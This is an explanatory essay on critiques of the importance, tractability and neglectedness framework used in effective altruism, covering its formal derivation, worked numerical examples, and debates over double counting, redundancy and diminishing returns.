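# Critiques of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework: double counting and redundancy

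## How the framework turns three factors into good done per dollar

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is a method for comparing problems as different as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war. Its users want to know where another dollar or year of work would do the most good. They judge each problem by how large it is (importance), how readily it yields to effort (tractability) and how little effort others already put into it (neglectedness). The framework comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. People in the movement use it to choose careers and direct grants. Most critics accept that all three factors matter but doubt that anyone can separate them, or needs to.

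### From a checklist to a formula

According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page, Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework around 2013. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was then building GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) announced that it would look for promising causes rather than promising charities. A cause is roughly a problem to work on, whereas an intervention is a particular way of working on it. GiveWell wanted causes with unusually little philanthropic money and presence relative to their importance and tractability. It planned to examine many causes at a "shallow" level, spending about 20 hours on each, so people who did not yet know a field well had to be able to apply the criteria.

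A year later, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014) defined the criteria for political causes. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large policy victory, and tractability was the prospect of winning one. The third criterion, crowdedness, was how much of the existing advocacy pushed in the same direction. Karnofsky gave no rule for combining the criteria, but he favoured causes that stood out clearly on one and held up well on the other two. He also acknowledged that the criteria overlap, which critics later attacked. Estimating the value of a "large victory" requires some idea of which victories are possible, and gaps in the existing effort are themselves a reason to expect that a newcomer will make progress.

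Coefficient Giving still uses this informal version. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* presents the criteria as "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness. The organisation reports that it has gradually put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it finds hard to assess over the medium term. Its main example is lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year and drew only about $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before Coefficient Giving launched a fund to address it in 2024.

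The quantitative version of the framework came from Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 paper *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which estimates what a dollar of research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt assumed that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is everything spent on the problem so far and k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z. Here B looks like importance, 1/z like neglectedness and k like tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were already using informally, and took the match as some evidence that the model was robust. However, the derivation suits only problems that a discovery might settle permanently, such as finding a malaria vaccine. Cotton-Barratt excluded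 work like handing out bednets, where people scale up something whose cost-effectiveness they roughly know.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with high social impact, published its own quantitative version of the framework in 2016, with the factors named scale, solvability and neglectedness.

### The three ratios

What a donor wants is the expected good done per extra dollar. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the organisation explains that this is hard to estimate in one piece, and so it breaks the quantity into three:

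- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done per extra dollar.

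Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, and tractability is usually quoted as the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a problem is tractable if a given sum of money would achieve a lot. The formal definition uses a percentage increase in resources, and the same percentage costs very different sums in different fields. For example, $10,000 is a 10% increase for a problem that receives $100,000 a year and a 0.0001% increase for one that receives $10 billion. Neglectedness converts the percentage back into dollars.

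Suppose that solving some problem would be worth 1,000,000 years of healthy life, that people now spend $10 million a year on it, and that doubling the spending would solve 10% of it. One extra dollar is a ten-millionth of the current budget. The product is

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.01 healthy years per dollar,

or $100 per healthy year. The long way round gives the same answer, since a further $10 million would solve a tenth of the problem and so secure 100,000 healthy years.

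### The same thing as a derivative

The calculation gives marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar, given what people already spend. It can differ greatly from the average. If the $10 million now going to the problem secures 400,000 years of healthy life, the average cost is $25 per year, but the next $10 million buys healthy years at $100 each. A foundation with many causes to fund also needs the marginal figure, because it can do more good by moving money from causes where the next dollar does less to causes where it does more. Oehlsen (2024) names equalising marginal returns as one of two key frameworks Open Philanthropy used to choose causes in global health and wellbeing, the other being importance, neglectedness and tractability.

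A little calculus makes the structure easier to see. Let I be importance, let p(r) be the share of the problem solved when total resources are r, and let R be the resources already committed. The next dollar solves a share p′(R), the slope of the curve at the present level of spending. Marginal cost-effectiveness is therefore I × p′(R). Multiplying and dividing by R gives

I × p′(R) = I × [R p′(R)] × [1/R].

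The first bracket is tractability. A 1% increase in resources costs R/100 dollars, so it solves about R p′(R)/100 of the problem. The second bracket is neglectedness, which is large when R is small. The equation holds for any smooth curve because it only involves multiplying by R/R. The cancellation therefore doesn't show by itself that neglected problems are better places to give, since that depends on the shape of p.

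### Diminishing and logarithmic returns

The usual assumption is that returns diminish, with each further dollar achieving less than the one before, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates this with child vaccination. By one estimate, expanding coverage in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Organisations such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

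Logarithmic returns are a particular kind of diminishing returns, in which every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. In the example, going from $10 million to $20 million solves 10%, going from $20 million to $40 million solves another 10%, and so does going from $40 million to $80 million. Each step secures 100,000 healthy years, at $100, then $200, then $400 apiece. (The pattern has to stop somewhere, since nobody can solve more than the whole problem.)

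Under logarithmic returns, p(r) = a + k ln r, where a and k are constants. The slope is k/r, so tractability, R p′(R), equals k at every level of funding, and crowding affects the value of the next dollar only through the factor 1/R. The formal version fits this case best. If two problems are equally important and equally tractable, but one receives $1 billion a year and the other $10 billion, the next dollar does exactly ten times as much good on the first.

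The $100 per healthy year in the worked example is an average over the whole doubling, so it only approximates the cost at the margin. If a doubling solves 10% of the problem, then under logarithmic returns k is 0.10/ln 2, or about 0.144, and the next dollar buys 0.0144 healthy years, at about $69 each. The average and marginal costs differ by the same factor for every problem, so using the average does not change the rankings.

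Cotton-Barratt argued, in the same series of essays, that expected benefits should often scale with the logarithm of spending when the difficulty of a problem is unknown. Suppose the budget needed for a solution is as likely to lie between $20 million and $40 million as between $40 million and $80 million, and so on. Then each doubling of spending carries the same chance of success. A bad guess about difficulty therefore has a limited effect on the estimate. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount so far. The formula divides by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and gives roughly $22 of benefit per dollar. If the guess had been 1,000 times the amount so far, the result would have fallen only to about $14.

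An argument from ignorance weakens as people learn more about a problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) gave the example of COVID vaccines early in the pandemic. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would not have vaccinated billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly would have, so the early doublings were worth far less than the late ones. 80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most plausible general shape but says returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people are working on an issue.

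Which resources to count also depends on the problem. Bednets wear out after about two years, so only spending within that period matters. A vaccine needs inventing only once, so all past spending on the research counts.

### Scores that add

Problems differ so much that raw numbers are awkward to use. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a ratio of at least 3,000. 80,000 Hours therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a user adds the three scores instead of multiplying the three quantities. On this scale, global health and factory farming differ by about seven points of neglectedness.

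The worked example lands on round numbers, if one reads its million healthy years as a yearly figure, as the 80,000 Hours rubric does:

| Factor | Value in the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (scale) | 1,000,000 healthy years | 8 |
| Tractability (solvability) | a doubling solves 10% | 6 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million a year | 8 |
| Total | 0.01 healthy years per dollar | 22 |

The total score can be converted back into good done. 80,000 Hours equates a score of 20 with one extra worker adding 100 healthy years per year, and a score of 24 with 10,000, so a score of 22 corresponds to 1,000. Calculating from dollars gives the same result. The rubric equates $10 million with 100 full-time staff, or $100,000 per worker, and at 0.01 healthy years per dollar, $100,000 adds 1,000 healthy years.

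80,000 Hours acknowledges that the scores are coarse. It is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their totals differ by four points or more, but treats a gap of three or less, a factor of up to about 32, as closer to a toss-up. On its rubric, importance spans eight powers of ten, neglectedness six and tractability four. Kwa thinks tractability varies by only two or three powers of ten among problems people seriously analyse. If so, tractability, the hardest factor to estimate, usually affects the ranking least, and the ranking depends a good deal on how people measure importance and neglectedness.

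### Three separate complaints

80,000 Hours recommends its quantitative version partly because, it says, the informal one "can lead to some issues like double counting". Exact definitions help only if the people assigning the scores follow them, and critics object both to the definitions and to how people use them. They make three objections, which are easy to confuse with one another.

The double-counting objection is that one fact about a problem raises its score under more than one factor when the formula calls for counting it once. The overlap objection is that neglectedness is only one of the many things that determine how much of a problem a dollar can solve, so it should not be a separate factor alongside tractability. The redundancy objection is that anyone who can estimate the good done per dollar directly does not need the three factors. 80,000 Hours itself considers direct estimates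 sensible where the data exist.

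## Whether one fact gets counted more than once

Robert Wiblin, a researcher at 80,000 Hours, made an early statement of the double-counting objection in a short forum post, *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (2016). He had sometimes seen people give one observation far too much weight because it fitted under several of the criteria. His main example was neglect. A problem that few people work on scores well on neglectedness, but it can also score well on importance, because the lack of work leaves the problem serious, and on tractability, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches. Neglect then makes up most of the case for the problem, when it was meant to make up only a third.

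Wiblin wanted people to keep using the framework but avoid double counting by scoring each factor while holding the others fixed. The scorer asks how important a problem would be if nobody were working on it, or how important it is compared with equally neglected problems. The scorer does the same for tractability, and has to treat every option consistently.

A commenter replied that this was strange, because the scorer starts with an overall estimate of how effective a cause is, splits it into three and then recombines the parts, losing information at each step. That complaint is fair when the scorer already has an overall estimate, but it matters less when they look up deaths and annual spending separately and form an overall view only at the end.

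### How large the error can be

Two problems with logarithmic returns might be equally important and equally tractable, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion. On the 80,000 Hours scale, they would score 8 and 4 for neglectedness and the same on everything else. A scorer might then give the neglected problem 2 more points for tractability, because the best approaches are untried, and 1 more for importance, because the problem remains serious.

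| Lead of the neglected problem | Correct | With neglect counted again |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness | 4 | 4 |
| Tractability | 0 | 2 |
| Importance | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Good done by the next dollar | 100 times as much | about 3,160 times as much |

The three extra points could turn a lead of 1 point, a toss-up on the 80,000 Hours scale, into a fairly confident verdict.

The extra points are sometimes legitimate. Two more points for tractability mean that doubling the smaller budget would solve ten times as large a share of the problem as doubling the larger one. That could be true if returns diminish faster than logarithmically, which 80,000 Hours considers possible. But the scorer needs separate evidence of that difference, because the neglectedness score already allows for the usual rate of diminishing returns.

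The extra point for importance is legitimate only if the scorer measures both importance and tractability against the harm that remains. Suppose each doubling of funding solves 10% of either problem, and the first $10 million has solved 10%. Going from there to $1 billion takes about 6.6 doublings, so the better-funded problem is about 76% solved. That leaves 90% of the neglected problem and 24% of the other, which gives the neglected problem about 1.2 more points for importance. The next doubling solves 11% of what remains of the neglected problem and 42% of what remains of the other, so the neglected problem loses the same 1.2 points on tractability. A scorer who measures importance by the remaining harm but tractability by the whole problem wrongly keeps the 1.2 points. The 80,000 Hours documentation leaves some room for confusion, since it defines solvability as a fraction of the "remaining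 problem" but its scoring table refers to the problem as defined under scale.

The evidence that people make these mistakes is anecdotal. Besides Wiblin's remark, there is a brief forum exchange, *Importance, Tractibility and Neglectedness should not have equal weight*. Its author had seen a few people estimate what one more person or dollar would achieve, which already takes diminishing returns into account, and then add a neglectedness score. The author did not object to the formal definitions and thought the mistake was typical of rough work. Neither writer names an evaluation that contains such a mistake.

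### Related factors and the formula

Multiplying the three factors does not require them to be independent. 80,000 Hours announced its quantitative definition of solvability in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. A commenter on that post gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to create, where raising the funding tenfold also raises solvability tenfold. The commenter worried that problems with little funding would look very intractable, but guessed that their neglectedness would make up for it.

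If every dollar brings the drug equally closer, the rise in the solvability score exactly offsets the fall in the neglectedness score. When the project has $10 million, doubling its funding pays for another 1% of the drug, so it scores 4 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness. When it has $100 million, doubling its funding pays for another 10%, so it scores 6 on both. The total is 12 both times, which is correct because a dollar buys a billionth of the drug at either stage.

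Wiblin's remedy fails in this case. A scorer who asks how tractable the drug would be if nobody were working on it gives the same answer at both stages. The neglectedness score then raises the project's total by 2 points more at $10 million than at $100 million, though the next dollar does no more good at $10 million. Holding neglectedness fixed is safe when returns are logarithmic, because tractability is then the same at every level of spending. For other kinds of returns, the scorer has to assess tractability at the actual level of spending, as the formal definition requires.

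### Broad problems and narrow budgets

All three factors also have to describe the same problem. 80,000 Hours advises readers to assess scale and neglectedness together because the ratio between them matters. If someone divides the importance of a broad problem by the budget of a narrow one, the ratio comes out too high.

Double counting is a particular danger for anyone who follows the forum post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, which proposes assessing the neglectedness of solutions rather than problems. One of its examples is nuclear war. The world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of that on limiting the damage afterwards, for instance through research on food sources that don't depend on sunlight.

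Suppose, using invented figures, that nuclear war causes an expected loss of 10 million years of healthy life annually, total spending on the problem is $500 million, and doubling that spending would solve 10% of the problem. The extra money would save 0.002 healthy years per dollar. Suppose too that food research receives $5 million, could prevent at most a tenth of the harm, and would achieve a tenth of that if its budget doubled. The extra $5 million would save 100,000 healthy years, or 0.02 per dollar, so the neglected solution really is ten times better than the field as a whole. But a scorer who combines the full 10 million years with the $5 million budget, and leaves tractability at 10%, gets 0.2 per dollar, which is ten times too high. The scorer can correct this by counting only the harm that food research could prevent, or by cutting tractability to 1%.

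80,000 Hours uses the second kind of correction when people work on a problem indirectly. For example, almost two thirds of global ill health results from ageing in some way, and very few institutes study how to prevent its causes. But a lot of other biomedical research helps, and 80,000 Hours thinks it probably produces most of the progress. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct effort under neglectedness and then lowers solvability. A scorer who doesn't lower solvability will overrate ageing, because researchers in neighbouring fields will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

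Wiblin describes a related mistake with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. While GiveDirectly was developing and studying its approach, success could have benefited the 1–2 billion people with extremely low incomes, so he thought their number was the right measure of importance. By 2016 much of that research was done and additional donations mostly paid for more transfers, so he thought the right measure was now how poor the recipients were compared with other people a donor could help.

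People can also miss part of the spending. The post on neglected solutions says that only a "lonely few" organisations work on preserving rainforests as a response to climate change. A commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions.

### Uncertain factors that move together

Even with the right definitions, a scorer can get the wrong result by averaging each uncertain factor separately and then multiplying the averages. St Jules (2020) explains in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* that the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated.

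Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a problem is equally likely to have an importance of 100 and a tractability of 0.01, or an importance of 10 and a tractability of 0.10. The product is 1 either way. But the average importance is 55 and the average tractability is 0.055, and multiplying them gives about 3. This is too high because it counts the problem as both very important and fairly tractable, though it is never both. If the high values went together and the low values went together, the true average product would be about 5, and multiplying the averages would give an answer that was too low.

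Wild animal suffering is one of St Jules's examples. If more kinds of animals turn out to be sentient than people expect, the problem is larger, and any given share of it may also be harder to solve. But importance and tractability could instead rise together if there are cheaper ways to help invertebrates than vertebrates.

St Jules shows that this error has no general upper limit. It is limited, though, when the scorer can bound one of the factors. In the example, tractability averages 0.055 and is never below 0.01, so multiplying the averages can overstate the result by at most a factor of 5.5, however uncertain importance is. That is about 1.5 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, well within the range that 80,000 Hours treats as a toss-up.

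Averaging the scores instead of the quantities avoids the problem with correlation but introduces another. If a factor has a 10% chance of being 1 billion and a 90% chance of being 1 million, its average is about 101 million, which scores 16 at two points for each tenfold increase. The two possible scores are 18 and 12, and their average, weighted by their chances, is only 12.6. Averaging the scores therefore underrates the factor about fiftyfold, which puts causes with a small chance of a very large payoff at a disadvantage. (St Jules, who gives this example, puts the gap at about 2 points rather than 3.4, apparently from using natural logarithms instead of base-10 ones.) The safe procedure is to work out the good done in each scenario, average the results and only then convert them to a score.

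It is unclear how much double counting has affected real decisions. When a commenter asked for a case in which an organisation had chosen wrongly, St Jules could offer only one doubtful score. 80,000 Hours had given health in poor countries a 2 for neglectedness, the score its table assigns to $10 billion of spending, but had reported spending of about $300 billion. St Jules was more worried about individuals' own analyses. A later forum post, *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, accepts that the factors are dependent but says people overstate the effect.

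Another commenter, Flodorner, suggested that the scorer's own errors might be correlated because of the halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression influence other judgements. Flodorner later doubted parts of the comment, but the suggestion fits Wiblin's example well. Someone impressed by how few people work on a problem may overrate its importance and tractability without noticing.

### Neglect as a warning

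Low spending can also mean that other people have looked at a problem and found little they could do. The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* examines this with a simple model, in which the good done by the next dollar is

(P + u)/r.

Here P is how important and tractable a cause appears to the donor, u is whatever the donor has failed to see, and r is the money already going to the cause. If other funders gave at random, u would be unrelated to r, and a cause with a tenth of the money would offer ten times the return. But if other funders know things the donor doesn't and share some of the donor's values, causes with little money will tend to have a low u.

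Suppose a donor sees no difference between two causes except that one has $10 million and the other has $100 million. Taken at face value, the first is ten times better. But if everyone else is well informed, shares the donor's values and tries to do the most good, they will have moved money until the next dollar does equally well in both. The second cause must then be ten times as promising, and the donor gains nothing by choosing the neglected one. Causes with no funding would be the worst choices. Most real cases are less extreme. If the second cause were three times as promising, the first would still be a little over three times better.

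The post acknowledges that none of this invalidates the formula. Neglectedness is still 1/r, and the hidden information belongs under importance or tractability. The post suggests that scorers may want to start by assuming that neglected problems are less solvable, and notes that the solvability scores 80,000 Hours had published hardly varied. A scorer who did this would be right to let one fact affect two scores, raising neglectedness and lowering tractability, whereas the people Wiblin criticised raised both.

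80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. It still counts neglect in a problem's favour, other things being equal, because it thinks society is far from efficient at doing good. The best case is when others simply care less about the problem. Someone who values a cause several times more than the average person does can expect, by their own values, to have several times the impact by working on it. 80,000 Hours applies this to future generations, whose interests it thinks society badly undervalues. The post with the model similarly favours looking for differences in values over looking for neglect alone, because those differences explain why a cause lacks money.

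A donor therefore has to ask why a problem gets so little attention. A biotech worker commenting on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gave the example of a start-up making sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to specific targets. The start-up has almost no competitors if one counts only aptamer companies, but many if one counts every company selling laboratory tests. Customers may have passed over aptamers because something else works better. 80,000 Hours has a more encouraging explanation for the neglect of parasitic worms. The diseases they cause are far easier to treat than cancer, but get little attention because they very rarely affect rich people. Ageing is a harder case. Few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think they would make little progress.

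## Whether neglectedness is already part of tractability

An additional dollar usually achieves more when few people work on a problem, and tractability seems to measure how much a dollar achieves. In *The ITN framework, cost-effectiveness, and cause prioritisation* (2019), John Halstead argued that this overlap creates a dilemma about what tractability means.

If tractability means the share of the problem solved per dollar, importance times tractability already gives the good done per dollar, so neglectedness is redundant. If tractability means the share solved per percentage increase in resources, as in the formal version, the calculation needs neglectedness too. But anyone who knows all three factors already has a cost-effectiveness estimate. Halstead asked why such a person would use the separate factors, since the framework is meant for people who lack an estimate.

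He is right about the share solved per dollar. In the $10 million example, someone who knows that each further $1 million solves 1% of a problem worth 1,000,000 healthy years can calculate a return of 0.01 healthy years per dollar without knowing the existing budget.

His objection to the formal version is weaker. Suppose a donor knows only that doubling the resources committed to a problem would solve 10% of it and add 100,000 healthy years. Each healthy year costs $100 if the current budget is $10 million and $10,000 if it is $1 billion. The donor needs R, the resources already committed, to tell these cases apart. Multiplying the three factors does give a cost-effectiveness estimate, but the donor didn't have that estimate beforehand.

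A commenter on Halstead's post thought people could estimate what a doubling of funding would do without first knowing what a dollar would do. The commenter found it easier to guess the effect of doubling the money in technical AI safety research than the effect of spending another $1,000. Someone else replied that both guesses depend on how much money it would take to solve the problem. Whether a donor can estimate the doubling first probably depends on how they make the estimate. A donor who reasons by analogy with other fields can do so without looking up any budget. But if they estimate the cost of the remaining work, they learn the share of the problem solved per dollar first, which makes neglectedness redundant for them.

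### Two ways to redefine the factors

Halstead preferred a version developed by the research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It defines tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra unit of resources and treats neglectedness as one of many factors that affect it. Importance and neglectedness are usually easy to quantify, so the user first ranks problems by importance divided by R. The user then considers the other factors that affect tractability, such as political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and how much coordination a solution requires, and judges whether they differ enough between problems to change the ranking. In climate change, for example, nuclear power is much more neglected than renewables, but Halstead thought it was arguably less popular at any given level of neglectedness.

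This is close to the formal version in a different order. Good done per dollar is I × p′(R), which equals (I/R) × [R p′(R)]. The initial ranking uses I/R, which leaves R p′(R), the formal version's tractability, to be judged. The main change is that Halstead wanted a judgement of tractability instead of a score, and he accepted that the resulting rankings would often be inconclusive.

The procedure can still go wrong. Halstead suggested comparing the other determinants as if both problems were equally neglected. He acknowledged that this method assumes diminishing returns, but it needs returns that are close to logarithmic. Suppose the share solved rises with the square root of spending, and two problems that are otherwise alike receive $10 million and $1 billion. The next dollar does 10 times as much good on the smaller budget, but the initial ranking puts that problem 100 times ahead. Now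 suppose the better-funded problem is 20 times easier at any given budget. The next dollar then does twice as much good there, but a user who weighs 20 against 100 will choose the problem with the smaller budget.

The commenter who found it easier to guess the effect of a doubling also thought the second step was awkward, because the user has to pretend not to know how neglected the problem is. In the same comment, they suggested scoring only importance and tractability, with neglectedness as one input to tractability.

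Michael Wiebe proposed something similar a month later in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* (2019). He defined tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar and made it a function of "crowdedness", the money already going to the problem. Multiplying importance by tractability at the current level of spending gives the value of an extra dollar. With logarithmic returns, tractability defined this way halves whenever spending doubles.

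Wiebe preferred "crowdedness" partly because "neglected" ordinarily means improperly ignored, so that advice to choose neglected causes is close to circular. He thought the 80,000 Hours model was less intuitive than his own, but not wrong. His model makes it explicit that the user needs a curve, but doesn't make the curve easier to find. When a commenter asked how to apply the model, Wiebe replied that this was the difficult part and that he had no special insight into it.

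### Where the next dollar falls on the curve

Michael Plant defended the three factors in a thesis chapter, *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?* (2019), and named this as one of his disagreements with Halstead. He compared working on a problem to picking fruit, where people take the low-hanging fruit first. Scale is how much fruit the field holds. Solvability is how easy the fruit is to pick, and how much harder it gets as more is picked. Neglectedness is how much picking other people will do anyway. If two fields are identical except that one is full of pickers, a newcomer will do better in the empty one, but scale and solvability alone don't capture this difference.

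Plant agreed that two facts are enough when returns are constant. If every $1 million solves 1% of a problem, the donor needs only that rate and the value of solving the whole problem. When returns diminish, solvability is a series of assessments, one for each level of spending, and the donor needs R to pick the right one.

Much of this disagreement is about words. Plant uses "solvability" for the whole curve, whereas Halstead uses "tractability" for its slope at the current level of spending. Wiebe's function includes both the curve and the point on it. All three would reach the same answer from the same facts. They disagree in substance about whether a donor can learn the slope without finding R first. Halstead thought this was sometimes possible, because a donor can measure what an intervention achieves without measuring every cause of its success. Political opposition also affects tractability,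 and nobody insists on scoring it separately. Plant is right that a donor who starts from the whole curve needs R, but some donors may start from evidence about the slope.

### One poor person as a neglected cause

In the comments on Halstead's post, Plant also criticized the ratio of importance to R. The ratio is infinite for any problem that receives no resources, and people can draw a problem's boundaries wherever they like. In his example, helping any poor person is equally cost-effective. Poverty as a whole receives a lot of money, so its ratio might be low. But if someone defines "cause P" as helping one particular person who receives no aid, its ratio is infinite, even though a dollar does no more good for that person than for any other poor person.

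Halstead replied that this was an edge case, and that price elasticities, which measure how demand responds to price, can also become infinite but are still useful. He accepted that people need to restrict what they compare, but thought it was meaningful to compare the scale and neglectedness of, say, malaria and diabetes.

To see what Plant's objection undermines, suppose there are a million poor people, lifting each out of poverty costs $1,000, and donors have already spent $100 million. To avoid dividing by zero, assume person P has received $1.

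| | Poverty as a whole | Cause P |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, in people | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Resources already committed | $100 million | $1 |
| Importance ÷ resources | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share solved by a doubling | 10% | 0.1% |
| People lifted out of poverty per dollar | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Cause P looks 100 times better on the ratio, but its tractability in the formal sense is 100 times lower, so the full product is the same. Plant's objection therefore counts against using the ratio alone. The formal version works with any boundary, as long as the user draws it in the same place for all three factors.

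### Dragons in Westeros

*Against neglectedness*, a harsher forum essay, compares the formula to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros, the fictional continent in *Game of Thrones*. "Good done per dragon" times "dragons per dollar" equals good done per dollar, but the number of dragons cancels out. The essay argues that "share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" add nothing for the same reason. It also notes that the formula breaks down when R is zero, because any contribution is then an infinite percentage increase.

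A commenter replied that the cancellation is deliberate, because donors want to know the good done per dollar and split it into parts that are easier to predict, measure and compare than the whole. Whether the parts are easier to estimate is an empirical question that the algebra can't settle. Adding dragons to the formula doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the good done per dragon, but people can often look up a field's budget. If Kwa is right that tractability varies by only two or three powers of ten among serious candidates, even a rough guess at what a doubling would achieve is useful. The commenter gave no evidence beyond experience of evaluating causes.

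On dividing by zero, the same commenter said the formula works when the new contribution is small compared with existing resources, as it usually is. For a problem with no existing resources, the user can switch to the share solved per dollar. A more practical difficulty with problems that receive very little money is that set-up costs can make the first contributions less valuable than later ones, as Saulius Šimčikas's *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), listed on the EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page, argues.

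*Against neglectedness* also discusses problems that produce a benefit only once they are completely solved, such as eliminating a disease or inventing a vaccine. If the amount of work needed is fixed, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour counts equally. The essay concludes that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to these problems. That follows if people know how much work remains, as with the $1 billion drug discussed earlier. When they don't know, Cotton-Barratt's argument applies, and the expected value of another dollar can fall as spending rises even though the benefit arrives all at once.

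### The village

Another commenter on *Against neglectedness* thought the formula failed to account for diminishing returns, and illustrated this with cash transfers to a poor village. Each person's benefit depends on the total they receive:

| Total cash received | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 9 |
| $3,000 | 12 |
| $4,000 | 14 |
| $5,000 | 15 |

Everyone has already received $2,000, and a donor is considering giving each person another $1,000. Solving the whole problem is worth 15 units per person. Doubling the transfers to $4,000 would add 5 units, a third of the total. The donor's $1,000 pays for half of that doubling. The formula gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units, but the table shows a gain of 3, from 9 to 12.

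The error comes from using a full doubling to estimate the effect of a smaller increase. The doubling covers two steps, worth 3 and 2 units, and 2.5 is their average. The donor is paying only for the step worth 3 units. The actual 50% increase solves 3/15 of the problem, and with those figures the formula gives exactly 3.

Even the figure of 3 is an average over $1,000. The smooth curve through these points has a slope of 3.5 units per $1,000 at $2,000, so the next dollar is worth slightly more than that average implies. The formal version also gives 3.5 if tractability is defined as R p′(R).

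The shortcut can also distort comparisons. In a similar village where people have received only $1,000, a doubling brings in 4 units per $1,000, against 2.5 in the first village, so the poorer village looks 1.6 times better. But the slopes at the amounts already received are 4.5 and 3.5, which makes it only about 1.3 times better. The shortcut would affect both villages equally if returns were logarithmic, but here they aren't. The example is a good reason not to treat a doubling as a small change, but it doesn't show that the formula assumes constant returns.

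### When returns don't diminish

Several critics doubt that returns usually diminish. *Against neglectedness* lists reasons why later work might achieve more than earlier work, including economies of scale, new technology and research that reveals which opportunities are best. People may also fail to take the best opportunities first. The author found that only 4 of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia appeared to focus on factory farming, which the author expected most effective altruists to consider by far the most important problem on the list. A commenter replied that returns would diminish even if everyone else chose at random, because some of the best options would be taken by chance, leaving a careful newcomer with a worse selection.

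*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* compares charities with firms. A firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its competitors, so firms in competitive markets tend to grow until their returns stop rising. A charity can do this only if donors notice that it has become more cost-effective. According to the post, the Against Malaria Foundation's donors might notice, but donors to climate research might not, so a promising field could stay small for a long time.

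In the comments, a defender of diminishing returns cited evidence that research is getting harder. The post's author replied with the example of computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Because returns have risen when measured in transistors rather than doublings, the evidence supports diminishing returns only if the benefits of research depend on percentage improvements.

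Donny Feng argues in another forum post that most real-life returns follow an S-shape, with slow progress at first, then rapid growth, then a plateau. One of Feng's examples is solar power, which produces only about 7% of the world's electricity even though investment in renewable energy reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Feng thinks further investment will lower costs and help build the storage and grid connections that make solar more useful. These figures show that much remains to be built, but not that a donor's next dollar would achieve more than the last one.

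The formal version can represent S-shaped returns. Suppose that doubling a technology's funding solves 1% of a problem when the budget is $10 million and 30% when it is $100 million. The next dollar does about three times as much good at the larger budget. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the neglectedness score falls by 2 points between these stages and the tractability score rises by about 3, so the total correctly goes up. But someone who rejects the technology at $100 million because it is no longer neglected is mistaken. *Against neglectedness* describes this reasoning in conversations about climate change, and criticizes the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem for listing $8 billion of annual US government spending as an argument against working on it.

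*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, posted as a draft in October 2025, makes the general point that the formal version doesn't assume diminishing returns, because the formula is a chain of derivatives whose functions can have any shape. The conclusion is correct, but the post puts the shape under neglectedness. It has to go into tractability, since neglectedness is always 1/R.

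Increasing returns cause a problem that no definition solves. If a political reform achieves nothing until it has enough support, the first dollar may look worthless even though the whole campaign would be an excellent investment. Wiebe's model allows for a curve with increasing returns, but he noted that the donor then needs a rule other than giving to the cause with the best marginal return. The October 2025 post likewise recommends looking at the area under the curve where possible, but acknowledges that people rarely know the curve.

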